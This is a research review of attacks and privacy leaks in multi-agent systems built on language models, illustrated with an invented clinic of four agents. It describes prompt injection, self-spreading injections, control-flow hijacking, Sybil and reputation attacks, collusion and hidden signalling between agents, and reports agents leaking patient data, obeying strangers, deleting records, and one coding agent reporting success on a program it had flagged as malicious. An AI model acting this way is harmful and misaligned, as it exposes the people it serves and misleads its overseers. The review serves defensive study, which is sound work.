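# Attacks and privacy leaks in multi-agent systems built on language models

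## The problem that Hu and colleagues posed

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of AI agents that share a task. Each agent is a language model that acts for someone. It has tools, such as a calendar or a mailbox, some memory of earlier steps, and some freedom to choose the next one. Developers use these systems to write software, analyse data, plan the movements of robots and simulate societies. Because the agents share the work, each relies on text from the others. An attacker who reaches one agent may therefore reach the rest, and private data can pass between agents without a person seeing it.

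In February 2025, Hu, Dong and colleagues drew attention to threats of this kind in *Position*, a position paper, which is a paper that argues for a direction of research. Its nine authors work at the universities of Liverpool and Southampton. They argue that the protections developers have built for single models are not enough for teams of models, and that a team needs protection that works while it is running. Whether they are right depends on how such a team operates, so I will use a small invented team as an example from here on.

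### A clinic and its four agents

Suppose a clinic runs four agents. A coordinator splits each request into parts, hands them out and collects the results. A scheduler manages the calendar, a records agent can open patient files, and a mail agent reads and sends the clinic's email. All four act for the clinic, their owner. A patient writes to move an appointment and to have some blood results sent to a new doctor. The mail agent passes the request to the coordinator, the scheduler finds a slot, the records agent fetches the results, and the mail agent sends them. The patient sees only one email. Everything else goes through internal channels, which are paths inside the system that the user does not see. In this example, they are the messages between the agents and a shared file of notes.

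The clinic's agents would count as a multi-agent system under the definition in *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems. The definition requires at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The agents would meet it even if they all ran on the same underlying model.

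Leakage means private data reaching an agent, a person or a store that should not have it for the task. Suppose the scheduler needs to know only that the patient must fast before the visit, but the records agent sends it the whole file. Data has leaked, even if nothing has left the clinic and the final email contains nothing it shouldn't. This way of judging leakage is based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which assesses a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass.

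### Why a message can act as a command

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the email it has to summarise and the note from another agent as one sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing instructions and follows them as if its owner had given them. A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its safety training should make it refuse. The two can occur together, but an injection often needs no jailbreak because it can ask for something the agent ordinarily does, such as forwarding a file.

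Databases had a similar flaw. Attackers typed commands in SQL, the language of databases, into web forms, and the databases executed them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of a command before the user's input is added. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), this solution does not carry over to language models because a program can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. Any separation must therefore come from outside the model. In a more pessimistic post, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises readers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a confused model can do.

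In a team, the confusion can spread from one agent to another. A hostile sentence arrives at the clinic in an email, and the mail agent summarizes the email for the coordinator. The summary includes some form of the hostile sentence, which the coordinator receives as part of a colleague's report. The mail agent is now a compromised agent, one that began as an honest member of the team but that an attacker now steers. Propagation is the spread of the attacker's influence from the compromised agent to the others.

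Agents have to act on some of what others write, which makes it harder to keep data and instructions apart. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the approval may not exist. Likewise, when the records agent reports that a consent form is on file and the results can go out, its message both informs and authorizes, and a mail agent that ignored all such messages would be useless. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from cases like these that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always assert whatever fact would make the action proper, and a defender who rejects such assertions also rejects the true ones.

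That argument is strongest where an agent cannot check the fact. It is weaker for a clinic that keeps its consent forms in a database only the reception desk can write to, because an agent can check them there. An experiment in the same work also points to a simpler failure, in which a model exceeds its instructions even without a claim of authority. A Llama model whose user had asked only for a summary of the mail sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email falsely claimed authority for it, and in 49.8% when the email made no such claim.

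### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by their starting position. Some control only outside content. They have no account at the clinic and cannot edit any agent's instructions, but they can write something an agent will read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page on drug doses. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) calls this the best-studied kind of attack on agents.

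A user account gives an attacker a more direct way in. Someone with a login to the patient portal can send requests to the coordinator and split a forbidden question into several harmless ones: when a certain neighbour is coming in, which doctor sees patients at that hour, and what that doctor treats. Together, the three answers come close to revealing the neighbour's diagnosis, even though no agent has disclosed it.

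An attacker may also control one of the agents. Suppose the clinic rents its scheduler from a dishonest outside firm. The scheduler is then a malicious agent, which the attacker controls from the start, and it can send the other agents well-formed messages, such as a claim that the doctor has approved a transfer of records.

The remaining position is shared infrastructure, which includes the store of notes, the message router, the logging service and, in this scheme, the coordinator. Anyone who can edit the clinic's notes can change a patient's contact address once, and all four agents will act on the new address even though each is working correctly.

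An attacker's position alone does not determine how dangerous it is. One malicious scheduling agent may only be able to write to the calendar, while another can ask the mail agent to send files. A useful threat description therefore also has to state what the attacker can alter, how long its influence lasts, and whose interests are at stake.

### The argument for protection at run time

Hu and colleagues list four threats. The first is hallucination, which is fluent but false output and needs no attacker. If the records agent invents an allergy, the scheduler treats it as fact and the coordinator writes it into the notes, where the records agent later finds and repeats it. The second threat is collusion. Hu and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents, playing rival firms that set their own production levels, divided the market between them without any explicit agreement. They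 add that agents can hide signals in innocent-looking text.

One item on the list is data poisoning and jailbreaking. Poisoning usually means corrupting a model's training data. But agents also look things up as they work, so a poisoned reference document can do harm after training has ended, and the agents' joint reasoning may reinforce its contents. The last item, cyber threats, covers attacks on the network, such as flooding a service until it fails, and weak authentication between the services that a team of agents uses.

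Hu and colleagues argue that protection in a multi-agent system must run continuously and be able to trace where content came from. Defences against poisoning and jailbreaks concentrate on robust training and on cleaning the initial input, but harmful content also enters later, through retrieved documents and messages, and agents pass it on. Repetition makes it seem more credible, since a claim that three agents have accepted looks better supported than a claim from one. Checks made afterwards, such as searching the logs for signs of collusion, happen too late to intervene.

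This is partly unfair to existing defences, since a filter on a single chatbot also runs with every request, not only at the start. The stronger point is that a filter on requests entering the clinic's system does not check what the mail agent writes to the coordinator. Even so, it doesn't quite follow that constant surveillance is needed. The clinic could instead decide in advance that the mail agent may send files only to addresses that reception has entered, which is the kind of fixed limit David C recommends. Monitoring and fixed limits can work together, but Hu and colleagues mostly emphasise monitoring.

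In the clinic, their proposals would work together roughly as follows. A monitor follows the traffic between the agents. Each item carries an estimate of its uncertainty and a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from and who passed it on. For example, a note in the shared file states that a patient has agreed to a transfer of records, but its provenance shows that the claim began in an email from an unknown address. Scrutiny rises with risk and falls with an agent's good reputation, so the system closely checks a file transfer based on that note, but not a change of appointment. A moderator above the agents combines symbolic rules (explicit conditions that a program can check) with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property). It would block the transfer and start a recovery procedure that people help design and oversee.

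They also suggest unlearning at run time, which removes the influence of contaminated material from a model's internal representations. This seems the least useful of their suggestions for the clinic, because the false claim is in a file of notes that someone can delete. Unlearning would matter more for agents that keep training as they work.

The paper reports no experiments. It gives no algorithm for the moderator and does not specify which properties anyone could prove about, for example, the clinic's traffic. It also says little about privacy. The phrase "privacy information propagation" appears once, in a list of things to evaluate. Others have neglected privacy too. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against a list of threats that they had drafted with the help of generative AI, and found that data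 leakage was the second-worst covered of nine categories.

The same nine authors returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They give security its own section and move hallucination from security to the discussion of how agents reach agreement. They also rate ten types of application, from software development to financial trading, and mark security as unsupported in all of them. These ratings are their own judgement, based on one cited example per type. They replace the single moderator with a partnership in which AI handles routine monitoring and people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. People also have duties during design, development, deployment and maintenance.

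They now concede that formally verifying a full system of interacting agents is impractical, and point to a debate protocol in which two models argue and a verifier checks only a few critical steps. They still report no experiments, and none of the three security threats they now list is a leak of private data.

### When interaction makes the difference

An attack that succeeds against a team of agents might have succeeded without any interaction between them. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure, and the test for most of them is to remove the interaction and compare the results.

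| Role of interaction | Result of removing it | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from a single agent | The failure stays much the same | The mail agent follows an instruction in an email, as it would if it worked alone |
| Amplified by interaction | The failure remains possible but is rarer or does less harm | The instruction travels on to the records agent, which can open files |
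| Created only by combination | The failure disappears | Three harmless answers from three agents point to a diagnosis |
| A matter of relations between agents | The comparison loses its meaning, so a test must keep the team and vary the relation | Two agents that should check each other's work secretly coordinate |

By this measure, the position paper's list is mixed. Collusion is by definition about relations between agents. Hallucination occurs in any single model, though teams are claimed to amplify it. Flooding a service until it fails works against any networked software, so a comparison is needed before it counts as a problem specific to multi-agent systems.

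Few researchers have made such comparisons. Among 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, Yang and colleagues found 21 that test for an inherited or an amplified effect, and only six of those ran the same attack on a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works in a team, but not whether it would have worked as well on a single agent. Results are also hard to compare across studies. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but an attempt may be a message, an agent or a whole run, and success may mean anything from a suspicious reply to a stolen file.

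Researchers with roots in the older study of multi-agent systems, which dates to the 1980s, raised a more basic objection. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the new systems lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. A coordinator's script determines when each agent speaks and to whom, and several systems amount to a majority vote among copies of a model. If they are right, some supposed failures of interaction are failures of one model counted several times, which is a good reason to insist on comparing these systems with a single agent.

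The clinic's team would probably fail the test of autonomy, since the coordinator directs everything, but that is not a strong reason to dismiss the security problem. A sentence from a stranger's email could still pass through two agents to one that opens patient files. La Malfa and colleagues also note that earlier systems used formal languages such as KQML, in which each message is labeled by its function, such as a statement or a request. The clinic's agents write to one another in plain English. Labels would help them only if a program outside the language model enforced the distinction between statements and requests.

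## Laboratory experiments on attacks and leaks between agents

Most experiments on attacks between agents use small teams of agents that researchers build for the purpose, with invented tasks and secrets. The researchers can then plant a hostile instruction at a known point and track where it goes.

### Attacks that copy themselves

Early experiments tested whether such an instruction could spread on its own, as a computer worm does. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues showed that a single malicious image could spread exponentially among agents that read images, and they put the number it could jailbreak at one million. Spreading to that many agents takes only twenty rounds if each affected agent reaches one new agent per round. *Prompt Infection* (2024), by Lee and Tiwari, describes a text injection that replicates itself as it passes from one agent to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems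 Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), by Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, reports that such an injection led teams running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions, such as leaking data or writing scams, over 80% of the time.

An, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, *ACIARena*, on six widely used multi-agent systems. They combined 28 attacks with ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine to make 1,356 cases. In each case the attacker corrupts one agent through its inputs, its role description or the messages it sends. The attack succeeds if the team's final answer achieves the attacker's aim, which may be to divert the task, spoil the result or extract a secret.

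With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to divert programming tasks succeeded every time in two of the systems, while the same kind of attack on mathematics tasks succeeded at most 28% of the time in any system. An and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a hostile instruction is easy to hide in a long program and can change what the program does. In CAMEL, attacks on programming tasks succeeded only 20% of the time, much less often than in the other systems. This is because CAMEL's agents seldom complete any programming task, including an attacker's. They solved only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacked them.

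This test used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B because newer models cost too much to run. GPT-4o-mini resisted better on average than the larger GPT-4o, so newer models won't necessarily solve the problem.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, which is closer to the software people now use. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents and has more than 40,000 active instances. On an isolated network, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and travelled up to five hops from one agent to the next. This is a much smaller scale than a million agents, but the researchers had not modified the software to make it easier to attack.

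### Control-flow hijacking

An attack can work without copying itself if one message reaches the right agent. In many teams, a coordinator decides which agent acts next by reading status reports, for example that a task is done, a file would not open, or a permission is missing. Triedman and colleagues planted false reports in files and web pages so that the coordinator would hand the work to an agent with powerful tools. They call this control-flow hijacking.

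Suppose the clinic receives a letter that appears to come from a specialist's practice. The coordinator asks the mail agent to read it, and the mail agent reports that, according to the letter, a referral is on hold because the patient's history is missing. The coordinator's job is to clear such obstacles, so it asks the records agent for the history. The records agent receives a normal request from its usual sender and supplies the file. The coordinator then tells the mail agent to send the file to the address in the letter, and the mail agent does so.

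Each step looks valid to the agent that takes it. The mail agent is allowed to read letters, the coordinator to ask for files, and the records agent to provide them. But the agents end up treating a stranger's request as the clinic's own. Yang and colleagues point out that the violation can be seen only by tracing provenance and authority across the whole sequence. Computer scientists have known this pattern since the 1980s as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate powers.

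Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three frameworks, with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, running each variant ten times. Their hostile program would have given an attacker control of the user's computer, and they counted an attack as successful if the agents tried to run the program. Attacks through a malicious web page succeeded in 45–64% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. (Averaging their results by model gives 49–77%, and they seem to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files in one framework.) Standard prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

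GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when the user directly asked it to, but teams of agents built on it did so in 58–90% of runs after reading the web page. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the program to be run. This looks like a failure of the team, but part of the effect may come from the false report itself, because the baselines do not include a single agent with all the same tools reading the same page.

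Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, although their attacker is a malicious user. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o, first as a single agent and then in teams where a coordinator directed the other agents. The single agent completed 10% of the tasks. A coordinator that issued one action at a time to one assistant completed 3%, and a coordinator with two specialised assistants completed 38%.

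The specialists saw only fragments, such as a link to click or a form to fill in. The coordinators also refused fewer tasks at the planning stage, 40% when they had two specialists compared with 75% for the single agent. Adding agents can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how the work is divided. Hagag and colleagues found teams more vulnerable than single agents in most of the configurations they tested.

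### A dishonest member in a group decision

Some teams of agents settle questions by discussion. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, one of them malicious, to check 153 factual statements. Each agent first answered alone. In each of the next ten rounds, it read the answers and reasoning of the agents connected to it and answered again, while the malicious agent argued for falsehoods. The researchers repeated this with 113 mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents before and after the discussion.

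| Pattern of connections | Facts, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 95.0% → 66.8% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 94.1% → 80.4% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

The star did worst on factual questions and the chain did best, perhaps because each honest agent along a chain has a chance to stop a falsehood. On mathematics, the ranking was different and the losses were much smaller, possibly because agents can check a calculation by redoing it, whereas they can only recall a fact. Adding honest agents to a star lowered accuracy slightly rather than diluting the attacker's influence. However, groups mostly resisted prejudiced or dangerous content, so the results for false facts do not apply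 to everything an attacker might want to spread.

The pattern of connections between agents also doesn't reliably predict by itself whether an attack will succeed. When An and colleagues kept the pattern fixed and changed only the agents' roles, the same attack went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. A clinic therefore could not make its agents safe just by changing which ones communicate with each other.

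### Private data in messages between agents

Agents can leak sensitive data without being attacked. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario contains a store of sensitive facts, typically 29, of which about three are needed for the task. Two experts in the field judged which facts were necessary. The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable runs, each containing both versions.

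A channel counts as leaking in a run if at least one unnecessary fact appears in it, even in paraphrase. To find leaks, the researchers searched for planted markers and for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and had a language model judge the rest. The model accounted for 82% of the leaks they classified. A human expert who checked 100 detected leaks agreed with 94 of them.

The two-agent teams leaked information in their final outputs in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. Some of that improvement may come from the more structured instructions that only the teams received. But there were leaks in the messages between the two agents in 68.8% of runs, and in their shared memory in 46.7%.

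In 2,076 runs (41.7% of the total), an internal channel leaked while the final output was clean. The abstract reports this figure as 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem, because about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere had a clean output. Inspecting only the output would have missed all of these runs.

| Model, in two-agent teams | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Clean output, internal leak |
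|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

The amount leaked varied widely between the five models, but messages between agents leaked more than outputs in all of them. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this to agents' tendency to pass on the full context of a task when they delegate it, instead of selecting what the next agent needs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. Healthcare was the worst of the four fields, with messages leaking data in 87.1% of runs.

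Attackers made almost no difference to how often messages leaked. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one, who controlled a tool or an agent's role. El Yagoubi and colleagues claim elsewhere in the paper that attacks raise message leakage from about 30% to 69%, but the 30% figure comes from a separate, smaller set of tests, and their own breakdown contradicts the claim.

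Filtering the final output does not stop internal leaks either. In a separate set of scenarios without attackers, a filter cut output leaks from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%, because it did not check the internal messages. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced internal leaks only to 29%. The researchers also built a prototype that filtered messages and memory, which cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents needed to share the data that the filter removed.

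### Sharing within one owner's system

The clinic's records agent and scheduler work for the same owner, and a patient may not care which of the clinic's programs handles a diagnosis. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that internal oversharing is not in itself a breach of confidentiality, but they argue that it can violate data minimisation, the principle in European and other privacy law that an organisation should use only the personal data a task requires. Internal messages may also end up in logs that outsiders can read, and an attacker who later compromises one agent can steal whatever it has received.

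The argument about the risk of later theft seems sound, but the 68.8% does not measure how often theft occurs. A smaller test in the same work provides more direct evidence against the objection. In 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to external tools in 62–86% of cases, and this data leaves the owner's system if another company runs the tool.

The definition of a leak is also strict: one unnecessary fact out of about 26 is enough, and a passing mention of an address counts as much as a full medical history. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge misses 7.4% of leaks. But the judge also flags 4.8% of harmless passages, and a single false alarm can make a whole run count as leaking. All five models date from 2024 and the teams had only two agents, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about large teams of current models.

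The test is too lenient in one respect. It checks each channel for individual secrets, so it would miss a private fact that someone could infer by combining harmless answers, as with the neighbour's diagnosis. The answers may even go to different people. Suppose the scheduler tells a caller that the clinic sees only dialysis patients on Tuesday afternoons, and the mail agent confirms to an employer that a member of staff has an appointment there on Tuesday at three. Anyone who has both messages can infer the employee's diagnosis.

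### Comparing results across experiments

Six of the evaluations in the September 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, among them *AgentLeak*, included a comparison with a single agent. *ACIARena* is not one of the six, so its 100% success rates on programming do not show whether a single coding agent would have followed the same instructions.

Nearly all the experiments also use closed teams. Of the 44 evaluations in the audit, 42 kept the same members throughout, and the other two let agents create new agents only under a single administrator. These experiments offer little evidence about what would happen if the clinic's agents began working with those of an unfamiliar hospital, or if the clinic replaced its scheduler halfway through a task.

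The attack success rates above also measure different events. Triedman and colleagues count attempts to run a hostile program, while An and colleagues judge the team's final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues report a rate of 79.9%, but they count every attacked run in which any sensitive fact leaks through any channel. Since messages leaked sensitive facts in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, most of these leaks would probably have happened without the attack.

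Even a complete record of a run may not show what caused a failure. Twenty of the evaluations examined full records, but Yang and colleagues found only one that explicitly mapped how events depended on one another. A log might show a hostile email, then a changed note, then a file leaving the clinic. Researchers would have to rerun the task without the email to find out whether it caused the transfer.

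## Red-team exercises and incidents on live platforms

In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. On a live platform, the agents they test have weeks of stored conversations, reputations among other agents, and owners who may not know one another. The agents also choose whom to contact, so an attack can take a path that nobody planned. To test the clinic's four agents this way, testers would let them deal with patients' own agents, a hospital's agents and some strangers for a month before attacking.

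One success in a red-team exercise proves that an attack is possible, but testers seldom count their failures, so the success rate can't be calculated. They also can't compare the result with a second copy of the platform where the attack never happened, or where only a single agent was exposed to it.

### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with over 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and paid one another. They had to wait 30 minutes between posts. They also voted on one another's contributions, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

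In one attack, the testers sent one agent a single message, presented as a game in which the agent had to send back private data from its owner's wallet and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limit. The attack used more than 100 model calls, at the owners' expense.

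Testing one agent in isolation could have reproduced part of this attack, although Microsoft Research says that none of its attacks could be reproduced that way. Such a test could have shown that the agent gives wallet data to a stranger who asks. The message reached five more agents and came back because the agents were networked.

Another attack targeted an agent's reputation. The testers got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, though the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The false claim still won a lot of support, and because a low score restricts an agent's tools, such a smear could also do practical harm.

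The testers also registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the same target about an invented audit and named the other two as independent colleagues who could confirm it. If the target contacted them to check the story, it would still be talking to the testers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several people.

One target received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had been writing to privately and a summary of each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where the text could affect its behaviour long after the conversation ended. Hu and colleagues had warned that repetition makes a claim seem more credible, and here a single attacker supplied all the repetition. Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied and some refused, including one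 that wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". It gives no numbers for either group.

In the attack most relevant to a clinic, testers used an unwitting agent to get private details from another. The target held its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The testers never wrote to it, but told the second agent that its job was to help the target settle in and to report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questions, obtained all four details over five messages, and passed them on. Its questions kept the pretext but did not mention the attacker, so a filter that looked for copies of the original message would probably have missed them.

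Some agents also became more careful. One started posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when refusing attacks that had worked before. The warnings seem to have spread in much the same way as the false claim. Microsoft Research reports no comparison with similar agents that never saw the warnings, so it is hard to tell whether they caused the refusals.

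### Model strength or network setting

Microsoft had earlier tested agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market. As Huang, Payne and colleagues recall in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o and some smaller models were very vulnerable to prompt injection there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. They contrast this with the network exercise, where they say even GPT-5 struggled. (They also say that the message spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account of the exercise gives six.)

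The two tests differ too much for the contrast between their results to establish that attacks succeed in networks against models that are safe elsewhere, though this may be true. The network ran only OpenAI's models, so the exercise did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks also differed, since the network exercise relied heavily on social pretexts such as a game, an audit or a welcome for a newcomer. Microsoft Research does not break its results down by model, so they don't show whether attacks succeeded as often against the GPT-5-class agents as against GPT-4o.

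Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the type of attack matters even without a network. They reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 with no special tactics, every outcome fell in the range where both sides profit. They then used a model to generate about 30,000 odd tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. For example, a buyer might claim that its payment software had a mathematical limit. GPT-5.1 sometimes sold at a loss when faced with such tactics.

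A strong model can fail against a single counterpart if the approach is unfamiliar enough. To tell whether a failure in a network comes from the network itself or from an unfamiliar approach, researchers would have to test the same model against the same attack both with a single counterpart and in the network.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) did test Claude on a live system, though a much smaller one. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. All six used OpenClaw, the software for personal agents that *AgentWorm* also tested. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents could also run commands freely and rewrite their own instructions, which is more freedom than a careful owner would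 allow. In practice, though, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the timers meant to wake the agents often failed.

The table lists the eleven case studies and applies the test of removing the other agents.

| What happened | Did it need a second agent? |
|---|---|
| An agent disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret survived on the provider's server | No |
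| Agents ran commands and released email records for people who were not their owners | No |
| An agent refused to reveal a social security number, then disclosed the whole email that contained it | No |
| Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days | Yes |
| A tester's large emails overwhelmed an owner's mail server | No |
| A model provider's interface cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects | No |
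| A researcher's reproaches led an agent to delete records and agree to leave its own server | No |
| An impostor using the owner's display name got an agent to erase its memory files | No |
| One agent taught another to download research papers | Yes, but it did no harm |
| An agent obeyed a rule book that a stranger could edit, and shared the link | Only for the spread |
| An impostor got an agent to email a false accusation to its contacts | No |

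Eight of the eleven needed only one agent. (The last took place after the two weeks. The impostor wanted other agents to repeat the accusation, but what went out was email from one agent.)

Many of the eight cases happened because an agent failed to tell its owner from a stranger. Even the two Claude agents moved files and listed directories for people with no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance to injected commands in the marketplace therefore gives little assurance that a Claude agent will refuse a polite request from someone without that authority.

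The clearest case of an attack reaching towards other agents began when a tester persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a rule book, or "constitution", for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the tester, who could still edit the document, later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash complied by trying to persuade other agents to shut down and by removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted. This gave the tester a path to that agent but does not show that the tester controlled it.

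The nine-day conversation was fairly minor. A tester had told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, and they used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or under 7,000 a day. In an earlier trial, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

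### Attempts that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases that did not go as the testers expected. In one, which resembled Microsoft's self-spreading message, a tester asked an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. It also refused when the tester put instructions in an image, and again when the tester added fake administrator tags, in more than 14 variations. Microsoft's message had spread as a game, without this kind of disguise. The models also differed, but agents may recognise the signs of a classic attack more readily than a request for an improper favour.

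Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails directly. A tester wrote to the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, a method that would have failed if the story had been true. Each also took the other's agreement as further support.

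In the remaining case, agents helped one another. A different researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. They later discussed the requests in a shared channel, where Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. A test of the model alone could easily have missed both the agents' different responses and Mira's change of policy.

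Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies and five failed attempts, but these counts do not give a success rate. They aimed to show that failures could happen, not to measure how often, and they did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions.

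### Flaws in deployed products

Companies increasingly connect their agents through common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools and data, and A2A links agents to one another. In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on flaws in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had reported the same type of flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five had fixed it.

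The affected servers took an address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it led. Anyone who steered the agent could make the server contact internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The flaw in Google's product, a toolbox for connecting agents to databases, has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, and Google credited Mohiuddin in its fix. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan seems to have introduced the flaw when adapting it. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

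Mohiuddin's wider argument, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, is that an injected instruction can reach an agent as an ordinary task from another agent it trusts. The agent may then call an MCP server, which may hold passwords or give access to internal services. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting".

The five fixes support only part of this argument. In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake, and these teams did. But the mistake was a server's failure to check an address, which web programmers have long known as server-side request forgery, and an attacker who steered a single agent could have exploited it. Trust between agents did not create the fault, though it gives an attacker another route to a faulty server.

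These repaired flaws are not evidence that anyone used them to steal anything, and the Microsoft and OpenClaw attacks were tests. None of these cases is a confirmed loss caused by one deployed agent trusting another. Huang and colleagues mention a small real loss, documented by the Wall Street Journal, in which journalists talked an AI vending-machine operator into giving away snacks. However, the journalists deceived the agent themselves, so the incident is weak evidence about trust between agents.

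## Tests of defences and the limits of formal guarantees

When an attack passes through several agents, a defender has several places to stop it. Yang and colleagues sort existing defences into four kinds according to what they control. Each kind must be able to monitor some part of the system, and each leaves something that the owner has to trust.

| Kind of defence | What it must see | What the owner must trust |
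|---|---|---|
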